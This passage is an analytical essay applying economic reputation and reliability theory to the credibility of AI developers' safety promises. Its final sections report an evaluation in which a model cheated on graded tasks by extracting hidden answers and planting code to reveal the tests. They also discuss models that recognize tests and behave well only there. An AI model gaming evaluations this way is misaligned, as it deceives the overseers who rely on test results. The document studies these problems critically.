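The exchange rate keeps its advantage even if people learn about money growth one period late, but the two policies do equally well if the government cares enough about the future. The effect of a delay can be small. In the example with b/a at 6 percent and q at 0.9, learning of every breach a year later would raise the lowest inflation promise people can believe from 0.3 to 0.6 percent.

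Atkeson, Chari and Kehoe (2007), in *On the Optimal Choice of a Monetary Policy Instrument*, separated two qualities of a policy instrument. Its transparency is how easily outsiders can see the government's action. Its tightness is how closely that action is linked to the result people care about, which they measured by how much inflation varies for a given setting of the instrument. Tightness is always useful, but transparency is useful only when the government cannot bind itself, because a binding rule leaves no breaches to detect.

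An instrument can be easy to observe without being closely tied to inflation. Anyone can check whether a government has kept its promise to fix the exchange rate, but a fixed rate also imports the inflation of the country's trading partners. Atkeson and colleagues concluded that, all else equal, interest rates are the best instrument, because people can see them and a central bank can design its policy to tie them closely to inflation. They ranked exchange rates second. They noted that developed economies have generally used interest rates, while poorer countries, where financial markets often work badly, have tended to use exchange rates.

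An AI developer faces a similar choice. It could promise that its models will cause no serious harm, which is what people care about, or it could promise to run certain tests before release. Outsiders could in principle check that it ran the tests, but the tests are only loosely linked to harm.

### When a breach usually goes unnoticed

In all these models, people can at least see that inflation is high, and disagree only about the cause. If an AI developer breaks a safety promise, there may be nothing to see. Barro and Gordon did not consider this case, but adding one number to their model covers it. The calculation is new and does not come from any of the papers discussed here. Suppose people notice a breach with probability d, and never suspect a bank that kept its promise. The temptation stays the same, but the enforcement shrinks to:

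enforcement = dq(a/2)[(b/a)² − π²]

The lowest inflation promise that people can believe becomes:

π* = (b/a)(1 − dq)/(1 + dq)

The chance of being caught therefore works exactly like impatience. A bank with q = 0.9 that people catch half the time behaves like a bank with q = 0.45 that they always catch. With permanent distrust, the sum q + q² + q³ and so on takes the place of q. It equals 9 when q is 0.9. With b/a at 6 percent, the results are:

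| Chance that people notice a breach | Best believable promise with one year of distrust | With permanent distrust |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 50% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 5.0% |

Permanent distrust can make up for a good deal of secrecy. People can believe a promise of zero inflation as long as they would notice at least 11 percent of breaches. Below that, the effect weakens quickly. If people notice one breach in a hundred, permanent distrust lowers inflation by only one point from the 6 percent they would expect with no promise. The bank would lose 162 from permanent distrust, so a 1 percent chance of it is an expected loss of 1.62, compared with a temptation of 18 to break a promise of zero.

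With a 1 percent chance of being caught, a more patient bank could credibly promise zero inflation if it discounted the future at no more than 1 percent a year. A company whose rivals are only months behind it is unlikely to be that patient.

False alarms make long periods of distrust more harmful. Suppose people notice half of all breaches, but also wrongly conclude in one year out of ten that an honest bank cheated. If distrust lasts one year, the best believable promise rises from 2.3 to 3.0 percent, and an honest bank spends one year in eleven without the public's trust. Its average loss from inflation and distrust, with later years given less weight, is 5.7 a year. If distrust is permanent, a promise of zero is believable, but an honest bank loses the public's trust for good after ten years on average, and its average loss rises to 8.5. Five years of distrust also makes a promise of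 zero believable, and the average loss is 4.8. When people rarely notice breaches, distrust should last a long time, but it should be shorter the more often people are wrong about an honest promisor.

The obvious remedy is to make breaches easier to notice. *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending* (2025) models a public agency that receives money in advance and may divert it. In the model, audits that catch more diversion at the same cost lead agencies to spend more of the money as intended, at least among agencies that already faced audits. Cheaper audits also lead each funded agency to do more of what it should, but they raise the reputation an agency needs to keep its funding with only occasional checks. Fewer of the agencies that might divert money therefore stay funded, and total spending on the intended purpose falls.

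An audit can also end without a clear finding. In the model, this does no damage as long as it happens equally often to honest and dishonest agencies. Outside tests of AI models may not meet this condition, because a developer with something to hide could give the testers too little time or access to reach a conclusion.

### A safety test that nobody ran

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires it to test, before releasing a model, whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A rival is about to launch, and the test needs another three weeks. The developer releases the model with the test half finished, and over the next year nothing bad happens.

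A quiet year is almost as likely after a skipped test as after a completed one, because the model may not have been capable of giving such help, its filters may have stopped the people who asked, or nobody dangerous may have tried. A quiet year should therefore hardly change anyone's opinion of the company, but the people inside it who skipped the test could still conclude that they never needed it.

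The public is likely to learn of the breach only if an employee talks, an outside tester asks for the missing results, or the model later causes harm and investigators look into how the company released it. Nobody knows how likely this is. If the chance were one in five and the loss of trust lasted, reputation could enforce a strict promise in the model above. If it were one in a hundred, the company could credibly promise little more than it would do anyway. The percentages for inflation do not carry over to AI, but the chance of being noticed probably matters for AI too.

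A developer also has reasons to test that are unrelated to its promises. A disaster could ruin the company and harm its staff, an incentive the central bank in these models lacks. But most of the harm from a biological weapon would fall on people outside the company, so its own interest would justify less testing than the public would want.

Canzoneri's problem arises even when outsiders know that the company changed its plans. The company can say that its early results were reassuring enough to make the rest of the test unnecessary, but those results are private, like the Fed's forecast. The company may be telling the truth, and its framework may even allow for such a judgment, but a company that just wanted to launch would give the same explanation.

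A serious accident would not prove that a developer broke its safety promises, because a careful developer can run every test it promised and still miss a dangerous capability. If the public punishes every developer whose model causes harm, it will punish some careful ones for bad luck, but if it accepts bad luck as an excuse, careless developers will use that excuse too.

Outsiders might look instead at how often a developer holds models back. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2025) studies a player whose actions are public but whose reasons for them are private. Such a player can build a reputation for how often it takes an action, but not necessarily for taking it at the right times. A developer that delays one launch in five can become known for doing so, but outsiders could not tell from its record whether it delays the most dangerous models or the ones it loses least by delaying.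 In some cases, though, such a player can still gain the full benefit of a good reputation.

Restraint can also make a developer's judgment harder to assess. *Reputation without a Control Group* (Lashkery and Lukyanov, 2026) models an adviser who warns an engineer that the usual method may fail on a project. If the engineer uses the usual method anyway, the result shows whether the warning was right. If she pays for a more intensive method that works in either case, the project succeeds and nobody learns whether the extra expense was necessary. The more people trust the adviser, the more often they choose the expensive method, so a good reputation reduces the evidence that could confirm or damage it. Occasional outside reviews eventually expose a poor adviser, but this can take a long time.

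Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model for several months is similar. Outsiders can see that the company gave something up to be cautious, which is some evidence of its intentions. They can't see what would have happened if it had released the model in February.

### When people are unsure how to read the signs

So far, we have assumed that the public knows how the signs it sees relate to the promisor's conduct. It knows, for instance, that inflation above 8 percent is 66 times more probable after a breach. Noise alone then does not stop a sufficiently patient promisor from building a reputation. Deb and Ishii (2025), in *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring*, explain that in the standard models such a promisor can do almost as well as if it could bind itself, provided the public thinks there is some chance that it is committed. They found that this can fail when the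 public does not know how to interpret what it sees.

Their example is a firm that wants to become known for making environmentally friendly products. Shoppers rely on eco-labels but cannot tell those with strict standards from worthless ones. A firm that invests honestly and earns a strict label may therefore convince nobody.

Tests of AI models could create the same difficulty. A strict evaluator might find serious problems in 30 percent of a careful developer's models and 60 percent of a careless one's, while a lax evaluator might find them in 10 percent and 30 percent, respectively. If the public sees serious problems in 30 percent of a company's models, the company may be careful and its evaluator strict, or the company careless and its evaluator lax. People who start out thinking the second explanation twice as likely as the first will still think so after a thousand tests, because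 the results are equally likely under both.

In Deb and Ishii's example, buyers may expect the firm to behave badly and refuse to buy. The firm then gains nothing by behaving well, so it behaves badly, as expected. If a firm in the state where good behavior pays tried to improve, buyers would see signals like those of a bad firm in the other state. This can happen however patient the firm is, but only if buyers initially think a committed firm fairly unlikely, and it is one of several possible outcomes.

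Reputation can work again if the firm can teach people how to interpret the signals, even if doing so is costly. An AI developer might, for example, plant a known flaw in a model and let the public see whether the evaluator finds it. People would then have a better idea of how to interpret the evaluator's later reports.

One such demonstration is generally not enough. Deb and Ishii prove that a sufficiently patient firm can get the benefits of a good reputation if the public thinks it might be the kind of firm that keeps repeating the demonstration, with longer and longer periods of ordinary good conduct in between. If people can imagine only committed firms that give demonstrations at the start and then stop, the firm may again fail to build a reputation. In Deb and Ishii's model, the reliability of the signals never changes, but AI evaluators change their tests as models improve, so a developer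 would probably have to repeat its demonstrations more often.

The firm may also prefer to keep the public uncertain. Deb and Ishii note that a patient firm can sometimes do better this way than by committing to good conduct when the public understands the signals. A developer whose evaluator is lax would have little reason to reveal that.

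## What a record without disasters can show

Monthly inflation figures are noisy, but a few years of them are usually enough to work out what a central bank is doing. By contrast, an AI developer that promises to prevent disasters will, if all goes well, have a record made up entirely of years without one, and the first disaster could leave nobody able to respond.

### Counting clean years

Suppose one central bank aims for 2 percent inflation and another for 4 percent, and chance moves each year's figure up or down with a standard deviation of one point. Someone who does not know which bank they are watching starts with even odds. If inflation comes out at exactly 2 percent, the odds that it is the first bank rise to about 7 to 1, and a second figure of 2 percent raises them to about 55 to 1. Real figures would scatter around the target, but on average about two are enough to reach odds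 of 20 to 1. This assumes that each year's luck is independent. Actual inflation tends to persist, so people would need more years of figures, though probably still only a handful.

Now suppose a careful AI developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, and a careless one has a 2 percent chance. The careful developer gets through a year without a disaster 99 percent of the time and the careless one 98 percent. A clean year therefore multiplies the odds in favor of "careful" by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01. From even odds, the number of clean years it takes to reach 20 to 1 is:

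n = ln 20 / ln(0.99/0.98) ≈ 295

Telling a careful developer from a careless one by a record without disasters takes less time if the careless developer is much more dangerous. In the table, the careful developer's risk stays at 1 percent a year.

| Careless developer's yearly risk | Its chance of five clean years | Odds for "careful" after five clean years | Clean years to reach 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
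| 2% | 90% | 1.05 to 1 | 295 |
| 5% | 77% | 1.2 to 1 | 73 |
| 10% | 59% | 1.6 to 1 | 31 |
| 20% | 33% | 2.9 to 1 | 14 |

No AI developer has had a published safety framework for as long as five years, and even five years without a disaster would rule out only very high risks. A developer with a 45 percent chance of disaster each year would still avoid one for five years about one time in twenty. Five clean years therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the yearly risk is below 45 percent. After ten clean years the limit falls to 26 percent, and lowering it to 1 percent takes almost 300.

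More frequent reports would not speed this up. A year of daily reports that a company had caused no disaster would provide exactly as much evidence as a single report of a clean year. If ten equally careful developers each had thirty clean years, their combined record would teach us a good deal about the risk from the industry, but nothing about whether one of them was more careful than the rest.

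Slow learning also weakens the incentive to keep a promise. If breaking a safety promise raises the yearly chance of disaster from 1 to 2 percent, and people withdraw their trust only after a disaster, the breach adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of losing their trust. Even permanent distrust is then as weak a deterrent as it was for the central bank whose broken promise had a one-in-a-hundred chance of being noticed.

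### Failure-free tests of software and cars

Engineers faced this problem long before AI companies did. Makers of civil airliners have to keep catastrophic failure conditions below one per billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this limit would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over thirty years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show that a complex program was this reliable before it was used.

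They considered the best possible test result, in which the program runs for a time t₀ and never fails. For an observer who starts out with no idea how reliable the program is, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is:

t₀/(t₀ + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. This observer would have to watch a billion hours without failure, about 114,000 years, to give even odds to a billion more. By the same formula, an AI developer with three years without a disaster has an even chance of three more and a 23 percent chance of ten more.

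Few people know as little as this observer. Someone with good reasons to think a program reliable can be more confident, but that confidence comes mostly from those reasons, not the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants an even chance that a program will run for a million hours but will test it for only a thousand. This observer has to more or less believe in the million hours before the test. Littlewood and Strigini argue that objections to how they represent ignorance cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, also treats ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate by testing.

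In other kinds of engineering, the initial confidence has solid sources. A bridge builder can make a beam much stronger than any load it will carry, change a proven design only a little at a time, and keep the design simple. Littlewood and Strigini thought these methods worked less well for software, because a program usually fails from an unusual combination of events rather than too heavy a load. A good record can also end without warning. Bell's telephone switches in the United States, which contain complex software, reportedly met a limit of three minutes out of service per year until a large outage in January 1990.

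AI developers also keep replacing the product. A clean year with one model is only indirect evidence about the next, so people would really like to judge the company's way of building models. Littlewood and Strigini worked out what a run of successes can show about a method of development. If every one of n products has been a success and the observer started with no opinion, the chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models, the chance that the eleventh was unsafe would still be 1 in 12. They considered even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. An AI developer builds each new model to be more capable than the last, which may bring new dangers.

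Self-driving cars are an easier case, since a company can put many of them on the road at once. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND, calculated how far they would have to drive to prove themselves. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If R is the chance of getting through one mile without a failure, n clean miles allow a claim about R with confidence:

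C = 1 − Rⁿ

To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars kill no more often than human drivers, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Google's fleet had covered 1.3 million miles by 2015. The 45 percent limit above comes from the same formula, with years in place of miles.

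If the cars did sometimes kill people, measuring their death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet. A lower death rate would take even more miles to measure. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not establish how safe the cars were before they went on sale. Human drivers crash and injure people much more often than they kill them, so companies could test the cars' crash and injury rates within a few million failure-free miles. A car company can also keep collecting evidence after a fatal crash, which may not be possible after the worst kind of AI disaster.

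### When people learn only from failures

In these calculations, the developer's level of care is fixed and outsiders try to discover it. But reputation is also supposed to give the developer a reason to take care. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2009) examines whether reputation does so when buyers learn about a firm only from its failures.

In their model, a firm sells a product that is either good or bad. Buyers can't see which, or how much the firm invests in quality. The product stays good or bad until a change in technology makes it outdated, and its replacement is more likely to be good if the firm is investing at that moment. The firm's reputation is the probability buyers assign to its product being good, and they pay in proportion to it. In the version relevant here, a good product never fails and a bad one fails at random moments, so a single failure proves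 the product is bad and the firm's reputation drops to zero.

Quality protects the firm against such a failure, and this protection is worth more to a firm with a better reputation. If buyers are 90 percent sure that a firm's product is good, they pay a high price for it, which the firm loses if the product fails. If they are only 10 percent sure, the price is already low, so the firm loses little. Only firms with reputations above some cutoff therefore invest in quality. When products go out of date faster than bad ones fail, a firm below the cutoff is in what Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn call a "shirk-hole". Buyers expect it to stop investing, so they expect each new product to be worse. Its reputation falls, which gives it even less reason to invest, and eventually a bad product fails and destroys whatever reputation is left.

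A quiet spell may not help such a firm to climb out. As long as nothing fails, its reputation x changes at the rate:

λ(η − x) + μx(1 − x)

Here λ is how often products go out of date, μ is how often a bad product fails, and η is 1 if buyers believe the firm is investing and 0 if they believe it is not. The first term is the effect of buyers' existing beliefs about the firm, and the second is the effect of seeing no failure. For a distrusted firm, the second outweighs the first only if μ(1 − x) is greater than λ. If a distrusted AI developer replaces its models about once a year and a bad model causes a disaster once in ten years, the absence of disasters raises its reputation at most a tenth as fast as the public's low expectations reduce it. A trusted developer's reputation rises, but mainly because people expect it to be careful, and only slightly because nothing has gone wrong.

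Even a fully trusted firm has little reason to invest in quality when bad products rarely fail. Suppose the interest rate is 10 percent and products go out of date once a year on average. If a bad product fails about once every two years, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's equations imply that the firm could be willing to spend up to 76 percent of its revenue on quality. If it fails about once in fifty years, the limit is 15 percent. In both cases, buyers would gain enough to justify spending up to 91 percent.

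The result depends on buyers learning only from failures. When they learn only from breakthroughs that prove a product good, the firms with the worst reputations work hardest, since they have the most to gain, and the best-regarded firms make little effort. If investment is cheap and buyers see a steady stream of ordinary signs of quality, firms with poor reputations invest too. Investment can also fall when buyers learn from breakthroughs as well as failures, because a firm that can win back its reputation with a breakthrough has less reason to fear a failure.

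Some evidence from outside the model supports the pattern. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn cite a study of eBay by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, who found that a seller who receives negative feedback becomes more likely to receive more of it and more likely to leave. For AI, this implies that fear of a bad reputation would most restrain the developers that people already trust. A company that the public no longer trusts, or a newcomer that nobody has heard of, would have little to gain from precautions that outsiders cannot see. Unlike the firm in the model, it would still have its own reasons to avoid a disaster.

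### When a failure cannot be undone

In Barro and Gordon's model, breaking a promise hurts the central bank because it still has to set policy the following year, among people who no longer trust it. Some AI disasters might not be followed by that penalty. An engineered pandemic could kill many of the people who would otherwise have stopped trusting the company, and it might destroy the company too, which would be a severe but limited penalty.

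Lawyers and economists call a party that cannot pay for the harm it causes judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that costs $100,000 like one that costs $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. His main example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that could cause billions of dollars of damage with a nuclear power plant. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and then spend too little on safety.

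Suppose a company owns $1 billion and could cause an accident that costs other people $10 billion. Safety work costing $15 million would reduce the chance of an accident from 2 percent to 1 percent, which saves other people $100 million on average. If the company has to pay for any accident it causes, it can pay at most the $1 billion it owns, so the work reduces its expected payment by only 1 percent of that, or $10 million, and the company doesn't do it.

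The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where the company pays only if it took too little care. Doing the safety work would then free the company from liability, removing a 2 percent chance of losing $1 billion. That makes the work worth $20 million to the company, so the company does it. Shavell found that negligence rules generally have this advantage, although a company with few enough assets will be careless under either rule. The advantage depends on a court being able to find out afterwards how careful the company was.

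Voluntary insurance is unlikely to solve the problem because a company with limited assets has little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000, seven tenths of the premium would cover losses they would never have borne. Governments can require companies to hold insurance or a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that such rules can improve decisions about whether to engage in a risky activity, but may also keep out some parties who ought to engage in it. Compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful otherwise.

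The loss of trust has a similar limit, because people who stop trusting a company can take away no more than its future profits. Suppose these are worth $90 billion today and a disaster would cost everyone else $1 trillion. A shortcut that adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster then costs the company $0.9 billion on average and other people $10 billion. If the shortcut brings the company $2 billion by getting a model to market sooner, the company gains by taking it. A larger company has more to lose, so AI companies should become more careful about accidents on the scale of a chemical spill as they grow, but no company's future profits match the harm from a disaster that kills millions of people.

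Reputation can fail for the opposite reason, when the promisor expects things to go so well that it will no longer need anyone's trust. If everyone can foresee a bank's last year, the bank has no reason to keep its promise in that year. Barro and Gordon point out that people will expect high inflation in the last year whatever the bank does the year before, so the bank loses nothing by breaking its promise in that earlier year either. The same reasoning applies to each year before that, back to the first. Barro and Gordon allow for an exception when people are unsure what the policymaker wants, as in Barro's ten-year example, where the weak policymaker becomes unreliable only towards the end.

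An AI developer might come to believe that it will soon have a decisive lead, one so large that its rivals could never catch up. It would then need much less from customers, investors and perhaps even governments. If it knew when this would happen, it would be like a policymaker in the last years of a term. If it only thought there was some chance of it each year, that chance would act like a lower discount factor. With a discount factor q of 0.9 and a 30 percent yearly chance that trust stops mattering, the effective q is 0.63, and the lowest inflation rate a policymaker can credibly promise rises from 0.3 to 1.4 percent.

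The models leave out two complications. Breaking the promise might bring the decisive lead closer, which adds to the temptation. The public may also not know that the company expects the competition to end soon, and may go on trusting it as if it had decades of business ahead. In that case people would believe the promise, and the company would break it. A good record would not help them much, since Barro's weak policymaker also has a perfect record until the last few years. For a developer, those would be the years when its models were most dangerous. However, even a dominant company would depend on its staff, on electricity and on the government of the country where it operates, so it might always need someone's trust.

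### Learning before the disaster

Counting only clean years makes reputation look weaker than it may be, because a single failure can reveal a lot. If a careful developer's yearly risk of a disaster is 1 percent and a careless one's is 2 percent, one disaster doubles the odds that the developer is careless, which cancels the evidence from 68 clean years. If the careless developer's risk is 10 percent, a disaster multiplies those odds by ten. Investigators could learn still more from the developer's records, for instance that it had skipped a test it promised to run. This information is useful if the disaster is bad enough to prompt an inquiry but leaves the world able to act on it. People would mainly use it to decide whether to trust the developer again and to warn its competitors.

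People could also learn from smaller failures, if these are more common where large ones are more likely. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, argued in 1931 that for every workplace accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers have since drawn his ratio as a pyramid, with rare disasters at the top and common mishaps at the bottom. If the ratio is stable, people can estimate the risk of a disaster by counting mishaps, without waiting for a disaster to happen.

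On American roads, police and insurers hear of about 174 crashes and 71 injuries for each death, according to the figures in Kalra and Paddock's report. A company could estimate the death rate of driverless cars from a few million miles of minor collisions if the same ratios held for them, but there is no particular reason why they should. A computer does not drink or fall asleep, so it may avoid many of the crashes that kill people. Driverless cars may also have dangers of their own, such as cyberattacks, that would never show up in the record of minor collisions.

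Critics of Heinrich make the same objection about workplaces. Slips and cuts have different causes from explosions, so a company can reduce slips and cuts without affecting the risk of an explosion. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel found that BP had taken its improving rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem in software, where testers find the faults that cause frequent errors first, so the remaining faults rarely show. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A drop in errors is therefore evidence that testers have dealt with the common faults, but only weak evidence about the rare ones.

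The pyramid is probably most useful where the small failure is an early stage of the large one. A valve that sticks without consequences one day could cause an explosion the next, whereas a worker tripping on the stairs could not. Some of the incidents that AI developers disclosed in 2026 may be early stages of larger failures. A chatbot's everyday factual mistakes are much easier to count, but they are probably more like the trip on the stairs.

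Prices in financial markets can reflect the risk of a disaster before it happens. Mexico held its currency at 12.5 pesos to the dollar from 1954 until August 1976. For years before the peg ended, Mexican bank deposits paid more interest than American ones. On the exchange-rate record alone, savers seemed to be passing up free money by not moving more dollars to Mexico. Then the government let the peso float, and it lost more than a third of its value. Economists call it a peso problem when the possibility of a rare event that has not yet happened makes sensible prices look irrational.

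If lenders think a currency has a 5 percent chance each year of losing 40 percent of its value, they will ask for about two extra percentage points of interest. This premium is visible even in quiet years, and it rises when lenders become more worried. A government with a fixed exchange rate therefore pays more to borrow when lenders lose confidence, long before it devalues. If insurers or investors priced the risk of AI disasters, a careless developer could likewise pay more despite a clean record.

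But lenders to Mexico could study published figures on prices and government borrowing, whereas much of what an insurer would want to know about an AI developer is private. The developer's share price would be a poor substitute because it reflects only what shareholders could lose. The interest rate on peso deposits also worked as a warning because lenders expected to be around to spend the interest. Nobody can collect on a bet that the financial system will be destroyed, so a market price would leave out the disasters that matter most.

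## Why AI safety has no equivalent of the inflation rate

In September 1992 currency traders forced the pound out of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which had tied it to other European currencies. British monetary policy needed a new anchor, and three weeks later newspapers reported that it would have an explicit inflation target. According to the Bank of England's *Twenty years of inflation targeting* (2012), the new framework combined a numerical target for the medium term with freedom to respond to shocks in the short run. The target today is a 2 percent rise in consumer prices over twelve months, and anyone can check whether the Bank has met it by comparing the inflation rate with that figure.

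People can use the inflation rate to check whether a central bank has kept its promise to control inflation. They could measure several things about an AI developer's models, but none would let them check in the same way whether the developer has kept its promise to keep those models safe.

### What makes inflation a usable measure

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *How Can Central Banks Deliver Credible Commitment and Be "Emergency Institutions"?* (2016) that delegating monetary policy to a central bank makes a promise of low inflation credible only if the reputations of the bank and its policymakers depend on their success in keeping prices stable. That requires a way to tell whether they have succeeded, and inflation has six properties that make it a good measure.

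The inflation rate is a single number, whereas an agency with several goals can always point to the one it is doing well on. America's Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for example, must protect investors, keep markets fair and orderly, and help companies raise money, and the law does not rank these goals. Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, noted that the SEC's new chair planned to shift the emphasis towards helping companies raise money, which he could do without breaking any promise.

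Someone other than the central bank compiles the inflation rate. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics does this. Argentina's government took control of its statistics office in 2007. For years afterwards, official inflation was around 10 percent while private economists estimated more than 20 percent, and people stopped using the official figure.

New figures come out every month, so a breach shows up while the people responsible are still in their jobs.

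Inflation figures are comparable over time. When statisticians change the basket of goods they price, for example because people have switched from renting videos to streaming, they price the old and new baskets for the same period and join the two series.

A central bank doesn't control everything that affects inflation, such as the price of oil, but its interest rates have a large effect on inflation over a year or two. If people judged the bank by something it couldn't influence, such as the harvest, its reputation would reflect only luck.

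Finally, the inflation rate measures more or less what people care about. Someone who dislikes rising prices doesn't need an expert to explain why the rate matters.

A measure like this also eases Rogoff's coordination problem, because all wage-setters see the same figure on the same morning.

### Five candidates for AI

People have proposed or already use at least five kinds of measure for AI safety. An incident count adds up the harmful or alarming events that involve a company's models. A misuse-resistance test measures how often, or how quickly, people seeking dangerous help from a model get it. A dangerous-capability test measures whether the model could give that help, or do something harmful itself, without safeguards. An alignment rating is a developer's own assessment of whether its model pursues the intended aims. A composite rating, such as the AI Safety Index, combines many indicators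 into one grade.

| Measure | One number | Independent compiler | Frequent | Comparable over time | Within the promisor's influence | Close to what people want |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Yes | Yes | Monthly | Yes | Mostly, with a delay | Yes |
| Incident counts | Yes, but of what? | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Misuse-resistance tests | One per test | Partly | About once per model | No | Yes | Partly |
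| Dangerous-capability tests | One per danger | Partly | About once per model, with gaps | Weakly | Yes, but developers usually want it to rise | No |
| Alignment ratings in developers' own reports | Rarely | No | About once per model | No | Yes | Yes, if accurate |
| Composite ratings | Yes | Yes | Occasional | Weakly | Yes | Loosely |

These scores are rough judgments, and people who run the tests might dispute some of them. But no candidate comes near the first row.

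Incident counts look the most like the inflation rate, since anyone can tally them, but they need to be adjusted for how much AI is used. Road-safety officials divide deaths by miles driven. Nobody has agreed on the equivalent for AI, which could be conversations, users or hours of unsupervised work. If incidents double while use triples, the rate falls by a third. A company that looks harder for incidents will also find more of them, so a rising count may reflect closer monitoring.

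Misuse-resistance tests are closer to what a safety framework promises, but their results can make a model seem safer than it is. If a model's filters stop 99.9 percent of attempts to get help with a weapon, someone who makes a thousand independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Methods of attack also improve, so an unchanged model that scored 99.9 percent last year might do much worse against this year's attackers.

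Alignment ratings address what people most want to know, but each developer rates its own product. Composite ratings usually come from outsiders, but good marks for easy steps, such as publishing a policy, can make up for bad marks on difficult ones. The raters also change their questions as the industry changes.

### One model, three scores

The most developed capability measure is probably the time horizon that METR calculates for software tasks. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model has an even chance of success. The result is a single number in hours that is easy to explain and comes from an outside body.

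In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to calculate it for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that would reveal the tests METR used to grade it.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success gave over 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on other test scores that OpenAI had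 shared and on the long-term trend across the industry.

Each way of counting has some merit. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure is sensible if the model couldn't have done the task honestly. If it could have, and just found a quicker way, then 11.3 hours is too low. Excluding the cheating attempts avoids the question, but it left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, where it needed data most. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below that threshold by one method and well above it by the other two, and the developer could defend whichever method it preferred.

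Even a precise figure for the time horizon would not show whether a developer was keeping its promises. The time horizon measures what a model can do, which developers are trying to increase. In their frameworks, developers promise to strengthen safeguards as capability grows, and the time horizon does not measure safeguards.

The series also has breaks. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and changed the definition or the estimated human time of another 53, so only about 100 of the original tasks carried over unchanged. METR had good reason to do this, because only 14 of the old tasks would take a person eight hours or more, too few to measure models that were getting better at long tasks. The new set has 31. An evaluator can link the old and new series by testing old models on the new tasks, as a statistics office links two baskets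 of goods. But this works less well for AI, because the hardest new tasks are too hard for old models and the easiest old tasks are too easy for new ones, which leaves little overlap to link the two sets.

The figures also appear irregularly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that, because the group has limited staff, it may not measure a model until some time after its release and may skip some models entirely. METR also depends on the companies for access. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions. But it points out that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. People would trust inflation figures less if the statistics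 office needed the central bank's approval to publish them.

### When a measure becomes a target

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it to control something. He was writing about the money supply, whose fairly stable relationship with the rest of the economy broke down when the authorities began to rely on it. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

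Governments can manipulate the inflation rate too. Freezing prices by law lowers the index immediately but causes shortages. Shoppers notice the empty shelves, so they aren't fooled for long.

AI tests are easier to distort than the inflation rate. A developer that knows which questions an evaluator asks can, even without intending to, train its model to refuse those questions but not similar ones. Engineers naturally fix whatever caused a poor score, and after several rounds the model does well on the test but is perhaps only a little better in general. The model can also learn to raise its score in ways unrelated to the task, because training rewards any method that works. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating looks like an example of Goodhart's law in which nobody at the company set out to game the measure.

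A model may also behave differently when it has signs that it is in a test. Volkswagen deliberately programmed its diesel cars to recognize an official emissions test and clean up their exhaust only then. American regulators exposed the scheme in 2015, after researchers had measured the cars' emissions on the road. An AI model can recognize a test without special software, because test scenarios are often a little too neat and a capable model can notice this. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment and reported that the model had substantial awareness of its situation.

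Suppose an evaluator sees one model misbehave in 10 percent of tests and its successor in 2 percent. The successor may be five times better behaved, or it may be no better but recognize four out of five tests and behave well in those. Either would produce the 2 percent result, so the evaluator can't tell from the improvement which explanation is right.

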